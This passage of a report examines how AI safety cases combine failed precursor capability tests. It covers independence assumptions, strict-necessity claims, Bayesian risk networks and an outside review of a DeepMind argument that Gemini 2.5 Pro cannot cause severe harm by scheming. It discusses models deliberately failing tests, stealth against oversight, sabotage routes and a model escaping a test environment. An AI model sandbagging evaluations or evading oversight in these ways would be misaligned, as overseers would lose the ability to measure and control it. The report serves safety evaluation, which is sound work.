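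This calculation assumes that, among capable models and separately among incapable ones, a model lacking one skill is no more likely than the others to lack the second. The designers of MYCIN, a computer program that diagnosed infections, gave each rule a fixed strength regardless of what the program already knew, so that each rule could stand alone. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, shows that this amounts to assuming that pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. A developer who gives every failed test a fixed ratio, regardless of the other test results, makes the same assumption.

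The two skills can meet the condition even if they are related across all models. In the example, 65 per cent of the 10,000 models lack each skill and 51 per cent lack both, although only 42 per cent would lack both if the skills were unrelated. The skills are related because capable models tend to have both and incapable ones tend to have neither. A developer who notices that results on two tests are related therefore has to check whether they are still related among capable models and among incapable ones.

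### When the exceptions share a cause

A model that can break into systems but can't find flaws must get in some other way, and that way may not require writing exploit code either. For example, an attacker can download a toolkit that lists known flaws and includes the code to exploit them. A model that uses the toolkit well can break in without being able to find flaws or write exploit code.

Suppose the toolkit accounts for half of each skill's exceptions. As before, 100 of the 2,000 capable models can't find flaws and 100 can't write exploit code, but now 50 models lack both skills because they rely on the toolkit. Among the other 1,950, 50 can't find flaws and 50 can't write exploit code, for reasons unrelated to the toolkit. If those reasons are independent, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / 1,950, or about 1.3 models. That brings the expected number of capable models lacking both skills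 to about 51.3, which is 2.6 per cent of the 2,000 instead of 0.25 per cent.

The incapable models may also resemble one another, since a generally weak model will tend to lack both skills. Suppose that 75 per cent of them lack both, instead of 64 per cent. The combined ratio is then:

**ratio for lacking both = 0.0256 / 0.75 = 0.034**

This evidence lowers a prior of 20 per cent to 0.85 per cent. Multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios gives 0.0039, which would lower the prior to 0.1 per cent and make the evidence look nearly nine times stronger than it is.

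An evaluator can also take the failures one at a time. As Heckerman points out, the odds form of Bayes' theorem doesn't require the tests to be independent if each new ratio takes the earlier results into account. The failure to find flaws divides the odds by 16. Of the 100 capable models that would also have failed to find flaws, 51 can't write exploit code, compared with 6,000 of the 6,400 incapable ones. The ratio for the second failure is therefore 0.51/0.94, or 0.55, which reduces the odds by less than half. The first failure provides 4 bits of evidence and the second provides 0.87.

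The next table varies the share of exceptions that come from the toolkit. It assumes throughout that 75 per cent of incapable models lack both skills.

| Share of each skill's exceptions due to the toolkit | Capable models lacking both skills | Ratio | Estimate from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.0033 | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.0094 | 0.23% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 0.019 | 0.46% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 0.034 | 0.85% |
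| 100% | 5.0% | 0.067 | 1.6% |

Even if the toolkit explains only a tenth of the exceptions, the estimate nearly triples. In the last row, the two failures together are slightly weaker evidence against capability than the flaw-finding failure alone, which gives 1.5 per cent. Every capable model in that row that can't find flaws also lacks the second skill, while a few of the incapable ones have it, so the second failure slightly raises the odds that the model is capable.

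Counting capable models will rarely show which row is right. If none of 20 independent capable models lacks both skills, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of capable models that lack both is 13.9 per cent, the same as for a single skill. Showing directly that the share is no higher than 0.25 per cent would take about 1,200 capable models, none of which lacked both skills. Nobody has that many, so a developer who claims a ratio of 0.0039 is relying almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

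The independence assumption matters more with each skill tested. If a model lacked ten such skills and they were all independent, the odds would fall by a factor of about a trillion. But if 2.5 per cent of capable models rely on a toolkit that replaces all ten skills, the ratio can't go below 0.025, so the odds can fall by a factor of at most 40. Failures with a shared cause limit the evidence in the same way, for example when a model recognises every test and deliberately fails.

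A developer who knows about a workaround should therefore next test a skill that the workaround doesn't replace. If the toolkit gets an attacker into the network but doesn't help them reach the control system, a test of moving through a network will add more evidence than another test of writing exploit code.

### A pass and a failure

Models often pass one test and fail another. If 95 per cent of capable models and 20 per cent of incapable ones have each skill, as before, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. If the results are independent, one failure and one pass have a combined ratio of 0.0625 × 4.75, or about 0.30. This lowers a prior of 20 per cent to 6.9 per cent, whereas the failure alone would lower it to 1.5 per cent.

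| Result | Ratio if independent | Estimate | Ratio if the toolkit causes half the exceptions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks both skills | 0.0039 | 0.1% | 0.034 | 0.85% |
| Lacks flaw-finding only | 0.30 | 6.9% | 0.49 | 10.9% |
| Has both skills | 22.6 | 84.9% | 6.2 | 60.7% |

Two passes are also weaker evidence in the right-hand columns, because the tests partly measure the same thing. A mixed result is less reassuring in those columns because incapable models there tend to lack both skills or neither. Few of them lack exactly one, so a model that passes one test and fails the other is less likely to be incapable.

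### "It lacks at least one required skill"

Some safety cases rely on mixed or uncertain test results by claiming that the dangerous task requires two skills and that the model lacks at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one such argument, in which Google DeepMind claims that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

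If both skills are strictly necessary, this reasoning is valid, and it doesn't matter which one is missing. Adding a required skill can only help the developer, because it is another skill the model might be found to lack. If the skills are only near-necessary, a capable model might lack the added skill too. With two independent skills, 9.75 per cent of capable models lack at least one, as do 96 per cent of incapable models. The ratio is about 0.10 and the estimate is 2.5 per cent, which is higher than if the developer knew only that the model couldn't find flaws.

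With five such skills, nearly 23 per cent of capable models lack at least one, and with ten skills 40 per cent do. At most 100 per cent of incapable models can lack one, so the ratio for ten skills is at least 0.40. A developer who lists ten near-necessary skills and shows only that the model lacks at least one of them has therefore given very little evidence that it can't do the dangerous task.

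The phrase "it lacks at least one required skill" can also hide the fact that a model passed another test. Suppose a model can't find flaws but writes exploit code well. The phrase is true of this model, and a reader who knows nothing else would estimate 2.5 per cent. The full results give 6.9 per cent if the skills are independent and 10.9 per cent if the toolkit causes half the exceptions. Developers should therefore report the result for each skill separately.

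### The capability graph

With more than two or three skills, evaluators need a systematic way to combine the results. Balesni and colleagues describe most tests of dangerous capabilities as a procedure in four steps:

1. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows between them and no loops.
2. They define tasks that each measure one or more of the capabilities.
3. They run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can solve the task.
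4. They combine these probabilities into an overall probability that the model has the dangerous capability.

Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities explicitly. They also think current methods would very likely produce badly calibrated probabilities. The procedure is still useful for finding the unstated parts of an argument, especially in the last step.

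In the graph, an arrow represents "dependencies or influences" between capabilities. An arrow from flaw-finding to breaking in could mean that nobody can break in without finding a flaw, or merely that finding flaws helps. These two meanings lead to very different combined estimates. To combine the results, an evaluator needs to know the probability that a model can break in if it has both precursor skills, only the first, only the second, or neither. If both skills are strictly necessary, the last three probabilities are zero. In the toolkit example, the four probabilities are 61, 11, 11 and 0.85 per cent.

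The evaluator also needs to know how likely the skills are to occur together. Suppose the tests leave a 10 per cent chance that a model can find flaws and a 10 per cent chance that it can write exploit code. Someone who multiplies these and treats both skills as strictly necessary will conclude that the chance of breaking in is at most 1 per cent. With the four probabilities from the toolkit example, the same test results give a chance of 3.2 per cent if the two skills are independent, and 6.8 per cent if the model has either both skills or neither.

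The evaluator also needs numbers for the arrows from capabilities to tasks. If a model fails a task that requires both finding a flaw and writing exploit code, the failure doesn't show which skill it lacks. If two tasks depend on the same awkward software, a model may fail both because of the software. The evaluator therefore needs the miss rate for each task and some idea of which misses tend to occur together.

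Even a graph with all these numbers can omit a route. Balesni and colleagues assume that the graph includes every capability that could let the system cause harm in the given setting, but they note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring this. If nobody thought of the toolkit, the graph will leave it out, and the evaluator may set the chance of breaking in without either skill to zero.

They also assume either that the tasks cover every capability in the graph or that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. The second assumption lets developers run fewer tests, but it conflicts with multiplying ratios, which treats the tests as independent. If failing the flaw-finding test strongly predicts failing the exploit test, even among capable models, then failing both is little more evidence than failing the first. A developer who cites that correlation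 to leave out one test can't also treat similar tests as independent.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph with probabilities attached. Each node is a variable, such as whether a model can find flaws. A node with no arrows pointing to it has a prior probability, and every other node has a probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When there is evidence about one node, software updates the probabilities of the others.

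In the power company example, evaluators could add a node for reliance on the toolkit. The chance that a capable model relies on it is 2.5 per cent before any test and 50 per cent after the model fails to find flaws. The network would then predict that such a model will fail the exploit test too, so that failure would lower the estimate less.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to judge when AI has raised the risk of cyberattacks to an intolerable level, with probabilities drawn from test results, incident records and expert opinion. They expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions. They also warn that there may be too little data for a complex network, and that nodes with only two states, success and failure, can leave out partial successes and interactions.

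*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps, such as gaining access and stealing data, and estimates each step's chance of success from an AI model's score on one of two hacking benchmarks. These are the chances that attackers using the AI succeed, not that the AI has a particular skill, but combining them raises the same problem of dependence.

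Murray and colleagues deal with the correlation between steps partly by conditioning. Each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded and depends on the model's benchmark score. Because a strong model does better at many steps, the score accounts for some of the correlation. It can't account for a shared cause that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as a toolkit that only some attackers have. Experts' errors can also be correlated, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them, so Murray and colleagues take all the estimates in each simulated run from the same expert.

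Murray and colleagues also treat every step in their networks as strictly necessary. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they set the chance of overall success to zero after any failed step. They acknowledge that this leaves out tactics that help an attacker but aren't strictly required.

They conclude from this assumption that each step needs to be conditioned only on the one before it, which doesn't follow in general. Suppose an attack has three steps. The first and third both succeed if a stolen password works, which it does half the time, and both fail if it doesn't. The second succeeds half the time regardless. The attack then succeeds in 25 per cent of attempts, but an evaluator who conditions each step only on the one before it will give the third step a 50 per cent chance and arrive at 12.5 per cent overall. The shortcut is correct if success at one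 step implies success at all the earlier ones, as when an attacker can't attempt a step until everything before it has worked. The experts may have pictured the attacks this way, although Murray and colleagues say the steps in the formula need not follow the order of the attack.

Murray and colleagues say their networks can be used to estimate the chance of a successful attack but not to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. We therefore can't use the networks to work out how much evidence a second failed precursor test adds to the first.

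A fuller network would need many more expert estimates, and each expert already had to provide 50 for a single ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues note that conditioning each step on several benchmarks would multiply that number. They suggest that future work might instead use latent factors, which are unobserved variables, such as general hacking ability, that influence many results at once.

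*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". Its example is that an AI model with useful skills for creating malware probably also has useful skills for evading detection. Ignoring such a connection makes an attack look less likely than it is. If one event makes another more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a chance that both occur (*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)*, 2018).

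However, modelling the connections can require estimating many more quantities. Five variables have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten variables have 45. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities. The workshop paper warns that modelling dependence can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling it. It suggests keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing their results.

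A developer can do this for two precursor tests by varying the share of exceptions that come from a shared cause, as in the table above. If a safety argument works at 0.08 per cent but not at 1.6 per cent, the developer has to find out how many capable models use the toolkit. Running more tests of skills that the toolkit replaces won't show this.

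## What goes wrong when strict necessity is claimed and does not hold?

A developer who claims that a precursor skill is strictly necessary assumes that the exception rate ε is zero. If the true rate is a few per cent, the developer's estimate of the danger can be thousands of times too low, and every further failed test increases the error.

### The size of the error

The earlier example used a 20 per cent prior, a lack rate of 80 per cent, a miss rate of 30 per cent and an exception rate (ε) of 5 per cent, and the estimate after ten failed runs was 1.5 per cent. If ε were zero, every capable model would have the skill and could fail the test only by missing on all ten runs, which has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The estimate would then be about 2 in a million, roughly 8,000 times lower. If the true exception rate were 5 per cent but the developer assumed it was zero,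 they would expect about two in every million models with this record to be able to break in, when about 15,000 could.

| Failed runs | Estimate assuming ε = 0 | Estimate with ε = 5% | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 11 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 44 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 62 | 21 |
| 10 | 1 in 540,000 | 1 in 65 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 65 | 1.4 billion |

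Falsely assuming strict necessity hardly matters after one run. After that, each failure divides the developer's odds by about 3.3, while the correct odds soon level off. A developer who wanted an estimate below 1 in 10,000 would get one after seven failures, but with an exception rate of 5 per cent, no number of runs could justify it. Failures in runs 11 to 20 would lower the developer's odds by another factor of 170,000 while adding almost no evidence. The developer would learn more by giving the model a list of published flaws and testing whether it can use them to break in.

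An exception rate (ε) of only 6 in a million would double the figure of 2 in a million. To rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, we would have to test about half a million capable models and find the skill in every one.

The figure also depends on the misses being independent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of memory errors called buffer overflows. With better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt. Repeating the original test would have produced more failures without revealing this ability.

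### Doubt about the claim outweighs the test results

Even a developer who is nearly certain of strict necessity needs to allow for exceptions. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure of it, and would expect an exception rate of 30 per cent if it is false. The right rate to use is the average, 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. After ten failures, this gives an estimate of 0.9 per cent, about 5,000 times the figure for strict necessity. More than 99.9 per cent of that estimate comes from the possibility that the necessity claim is false.

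| Confidence in strict necessity | Average ε | Estimate after ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.0002% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 15% | 4.5% |

The guess of 30 per cent affects the estimate much less than allowing some doubt about strict necessity does. Halving the guess roughly halves the estimate, whereas lowering confidence in strict necessity from 100 to 99.9 per cent raises the estimate about fiftyfold.

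The general argument comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in physics experiments. They point out that when a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the report's argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs has two parts:

**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)**

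In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if it is flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second part of the formula, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If a report calls the catastrophe impossible, the first part is zero but the second remains. For the precursor test, the chance of a flawed argument is 10 per cent. If the argument is flawed and the exception rate is 30 per cent, the estimate after ten failures would be 8.6 per cent. Multiplying 10 per cent by 8.6 per cent gives about 0.9 per cent.

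To estimate how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in medical research. It implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are due to honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A necessity claim in a safety case may well be less reliable than a typical published finding, since it often rests on a few people's idea of how an attack would go.

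Experts who understand the theory can also leave something out of their model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. A developer who overlooks a way to break in without finding flaws makes the same kind of mistake.

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. Physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in any one of them would have been far larger than the risk they calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth having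 survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would be here to observe that. The corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion, so the collider was apparently safe all along, although the original argument hadn't established this.

Physicists continued to give very small probabilities of disaster for the next big accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them publicly put the probability that it would create a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. A mistake in the physics or the arithmetic is far more likely than that.

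Ord and colleagues answer two objections to this reasoning. The first is that a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the danger is lower than calculated. They reply that an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall. The second is that some doubt will always remain, so no argument would be good enough. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and that a little remaining doubt can be acceptable. Evidence about exceptions can also reduce doubt about a necessity claim. If the developer who was 90 per cent sure of the claim then tested five independent capable models and all had the skill, the chance that the claim is false would fall from 10 to 1.8 per cent, and the estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.17 per cent.

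### Why zero is worse than a very small number

If an evaluator puts the probability that a model can break into the company's network at exactly zero, no later evidence can raise it, because zero odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero. If the model then breaks into a replica of the network, the evaluator has to discard the earlier calculation and start again, or find some other explanation, such as a fault in the replica.

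An estimate that is merely far too low causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose investigators find traces in a real network that are a thousand times more likely if the model can break in than if it can't. An evaluator who started from 1.5 per cent would now be 94 per cent sure that it can, but one who started from 2 in a million would put the chance at only 0.2 per cent and might dismiss evidence that should have settled the question.

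Assuming that ε is zero also prevents an evaluator from learning about exceptions. If a model can do the dangerous task but fails the precursor test, an evaluator who is certain of strict necessity must conclude that the test missed the skill. This will sometimes be true, but an evaluator who allows for exceptions can also investigate whether the model does the task without the skill.

### How the overclaim gets into documents

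A claim usually becomes one of strict necessity through changes in wording as it moves from one document to the next. Developers seldom write that an exception rate is zero. For example, a security expert tells the evaluators that finding flaws helps an attacker break in. The evaluators list it as a step in the attack, and the safety case then states that breaking in requires it. "Helps" may mean only that models that can break in have the skill more often than models that can't. That would be true with ε at 50 per cent and b at 80 per cent, but learning that a model lacks the skill would then lower the estimate only from 20 to 13.5 per cent, whereas it would fall to zero if breaking in did require the skill.

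Citations can conceal the same change. A developer may cite a paper for the claim that a skill is necessary when the paper supports only the claim that it is relevant. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found this, among other problems, in the argument it examined. Summaries can also drop a qualifier. A tester might write that a model without the skill would almost certainly fail to break in, and a manager might report to the board that the model could not break in.

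The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) would catch some of these errors. One check is whether a key term keeps the same meaning throughout. In the paper's example, "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the main claims than in the claims that support them. Another check is for circular arguments, such as citing a test whose designers had assumed that AI systems lacked the ability in question. Because developers want their own systems to pass, the paper recommends appointing people inside and outside the company to find faults in the argument.

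### The assumptions that evaluators leave unstated

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what must be true for capability tests to show that a model is safe. According to the paper, developers implicitly assume that a model which does badly on proxy tasks is "unlikely to have dangerous capabilities, and therefore will be safe to deploy". This assumption treats a low probability of dangerous capabilities as a guarantee of safety.

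Barnett and Thiergart list three main assumptions behind tests of an existing model. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant threats, they must have brought out the model's full abilities, and success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. They think the third assumption might be justifiable for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might succeed by methods no human would use.

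They are even more doubtful about using precursor skills to predict what future models will do. They accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they say the general assumption that precursors are necessary "cannot, at present, be rigorously justified". A precursor skill and a dangerous capability might also appear together because some third factor produced both.

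Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development of high-risk systems stop if the justifications are inadequate. This would at least force a developer to state the necessity claim. But they also argue that unless the assumptions are justified, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. That goes too far if the assumption to be justified is strict necessity. If there is good evidence that ε is at most 20 per cent and b is about 80 per cent, learning that a model lacks the skill still divides the odds that it can do the task by at least four. Their requirement that the assumptions hold "with very high probability" also needs a number, because 90 per cent may sound very high but still leaves an estimate of 0.9 per cent in the example above.

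### Attaching probabilities to the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work could assign a probability to each binary claim in their template and carry the probabilities through the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the template.

They chose the part about new kinds of cyberattack, which relies on monitoring instead of proxy tasks. In their expanded version, the developer claims that it will detect such an attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to shut down the system. The claim about each step has its own evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. A further side-claim rules out delays between the steps, which makes seven elements in all.

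The paper assigns illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent to the three main claims, and others to the side-claims. Multiplying all seven gives a confidence of 20 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, so a claim with a probability of 90 per cent adds 10 per cent. The doubts total more than 100 per cent, which leaves a confidence of zero. To reach 95 per cent overall by either method, each of the seven would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard, and the full safety case is much larger. By the same arithmetic, an argument with 100 elements would need about 99.95 per cent for each.

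The results show that an argument can look solid at every step and still deserve little confidence as a whole. A reader of the binary version can't see this. Because the inputs were invented, the results don't measure the safety of any system.

But the calculation also exaggerates the doubt, because it treats every element as necessary for the conclusion. Suppose monitoring takes two days instead of one, but the update takes only three. The system would still go offline within six days, so the main claim would be true even though a supporting claim was false. Assuming strict necessity produces too little confidence in safety here, whereas it produces too much in an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues recognise that this assumption may contribute to the low results. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the calculation leaves out the chance that the conclusion is true although the argument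 for it is flawed.

### Are invented numbers any better?

Attaching numbers to claims has serious critics. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some of the methods can give implausible results and that advocates usually illustrate the methods with examples instead of testing them. Even the designers of the method that Barrett and colleagues used recommend it mainly for comparing arguments and put little weight on the absolute figures.

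Goemans and colleagues state their threshold of acceptable risk in words for a similar reason. They think that connecting test results to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. This is compatible with their proposal to give probabilities to claims, because a developer can say how sure it is of a claim without putting a number on acceptable risk. But those probabilities can also suggest too much rigour, since a reader who sees "ε = 5%" may assume that somebody measured it.

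Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini play experts from different fields and estimate how likely various objections to the cyber template were to hold. The copies gave a 66 per cent chance to the objection that evaluators might choose biased tasks under pressure, and repeating the procedure ten times changed the answer by only a few percentage points. Barrett and colleagues treat this consistency as a benefit, but copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, so they can agree closely on a wrong answer. The method did better than a forecasting website on one measure of accuracy across 100 questions about world events, but that is weak evidence that it can judge objections to a safety case.

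*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risk decisions with reference to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, gives the best reply to the critics. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice can't be avoided. A developer who refuses to estimate ε and treats a failed precursor test as conclusive is still using a value for it, zero, which is also invented and almost certainly worse. If experts can say only that ε lies between 1 and 10 per cent, the estimate after ten failures lies between 0.3 and 3 per cent. That tenfold range is wide, but assuming zero gives an estimate more than a thousand times lower than the bottom of the range.

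Another objection is the time required. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that attaching numbers to an argument with about 350 parts would take between 13 and 26 hours, depending on the method. They assumed an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence and did not time real users. Five minutes is far too little to estimate an exception rate. A developer with limited time would do better to study the few necessity claims on which the conclusion depends than to make a quick guess for every part of the argument.

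### Making a claim that the evidence can support

Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker, probabilistic claim with more. A developer who chooses the weaker claim can replace "breaking in requires finding flaws" with an upper bound on the exception rate ε, such as "at most 5 per cent of models able to break in lack this skill". Finding the skill in all of 59 independent models able to break in would support this bound, whereas no number of such models could prove that ε is exactly zero. Few developers have access to that many capable models, so the bound they can justify will often be uncomfortably high.

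Listing the known exceptions requires less data. A developer could write that a model might break in without finding a new flaw by using a published one, comparing a security update with the old version, or obtaining a stolen password. The developer could also state which of these routes the testers tried, and other experts could add to the list. But the list doesn't show how often exceptions occur, and a reader may take it to be complete. Goemans and colleagues assume several of their own completeness claims without evidence, including that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that filling in a documentation checklist doesn't establish that the evidence supports the claim.

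A developer can also narrow the claim until strict necessity becomes plausible. In the 100-model example, one of the 65 models without the flaw-finding skill could break in. If that model relied on a published flaw, none of the 65 could break into a company that had repaired every published flaw. The narrower claim would then be true of these models, but it would not cover companies that had not made those repairs. Narrowing therefore works best when the developer can limit who uses the model and for what.

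A developer can also narrow the conclusion by making a comparative claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that a system is at least as safe as the version already in use. A developer can defend this claim without showing that either version is harmless. But equal scores on a flaw-finding test would not establish even this claim if the new model were better at exploiting published flaws.

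Vague terms can undo any of these improvements. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case that replaced the undefined phrase "severe harm" with a numerical threshold but kept "stealth" without an adequate definition. An exception rate for stealth would mean little until the developer specified what a model must do to count as stealthy.

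## What did outside reviewers find in a published argument from two required skills?

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind made an unusually explicit argument that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They argued that such harm would require two skills, one of them stealth, and that the model lacked at least one of the two. Six outside reviewers examined the argument and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers did not accept that severe harm requires both skills, and they thought the failed tests were weaker evidence than the company's conclusion needed.

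### The two skills

The argument concerns a misaligned model that staff use inside the company. It covers three ways such a model might cause severe harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and corrupting people's decisions. The threat task is to cause severe harm covertly in one of these ways.

The first precursor skill is situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of its setting, much as a new employee learns who approves her work and which systems she can open. Google DeepMind divides the skill into knowing facts about language models and their surroundings, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking out new information. The argument requires only a "basic" level, which the company never explicitly defined.

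The second skill is stealth, the ability to get around oversight. In the argument, the required level is "top human-level", based on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as skilled as those people.

One branch of the argument is that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. The other is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness. The evidence given for this second branch is the model's results on five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests.

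The company stated its conclusion more strongly in the diagram of its argument than in the paper's abstract, where it called the model "almost certainly incapable". According to the diagram, the model "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The diagram also omits the qualifier "via scheming", which appears throughout the text. The reviewers understood that the company had made this broader claim on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

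### How the reviewers worked

The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's in London and the organisation SaferAI. Each worked about a day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the whole group. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

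Each reviewer first read the argument alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid adopting a colleague's view. The team then went through the argument claim by claim, looking for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim. They tried to show that the system was not safe, because the people who write a safety case tend to look for reasons to believe it. Reviewers who work this way will find more faults than a neutral reader would, so the number of faults matters less than whether any of them invalidates the argument.

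The reviewers also had to fill gaps in the argument. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google and its roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the argument when it decided to deploy the model or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

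### Harm without either skill

The reviewers thought of ways a model inside the company could cause severe harm and listed the skills each would require. In three of their scenarios, an employee's mistake creates the opportunity.

| The employee's mistake | Skills the model needs | Skills that would only help |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to seal off a test environment | Cybersecurity, long-term planning | Situational awareness, stealth, persuasion |
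| Approving a coding assistant's change without seeing the risk | Writing and modifying code | Situational awareness, stealth, persuasion |
| Giving too much access to an AI tool that looks for software flaws | Cybersecurity, writing and modifying code | Situational awareness, stealth, persuasion |

The reviewers judged all three scenarios moderately plausible unless the company adds safeguards. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so the first scenario is not far-fetched. Even a perfect test showing that a model lacks both skills would not rule out these scenarios.

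However, the scenarios count against the broad claim in the diagram more than against the narrower claim about scheming. In the second scenario, the change causes a widespread outage, and in the third, outsiders exploit a flaw that the tool introduced. Neither requires the model to have been hiding anything. The scenarios are also thought experiments, so they show that exceptions are conceivable but not how common they are.

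A different objection does apply to deliberate scheming. The attacker in the power company example could use a published flaw instead of finding one, and a scheming model might similarly get situational awareness from outside sources. It can learn about its setting from its instructions, stored memory and the documents it works with, so it has less to work out for itself. The reviewers think the surrounding software could also reduce the stealth the model needs. Google DeepMind mainly tested the model on its own, but the language model is only one of eleven components in the reviewers' sketch of a realistic deployed system.

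The reviewers also describe a slower route, in which a misaligned model weakens the company's safety systems through its routine work and a later model takes advantage. They think this route probably requires situational awareness if the weakening is deliberate, but generally doesn't require stealth, because people could not reliably check such a large volume of AI-written code. On this route, they disagree with the company mostly about stealth.

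The reviewers recommend that the developer replace "or" with "and", and so show that the model lacks both skills, because a model with only one might still cause severe harm. This argument would be stronger than the original, but it would not cover the scenarios in the table, where a model needs neither skill.

### Two accidents as counterexamples

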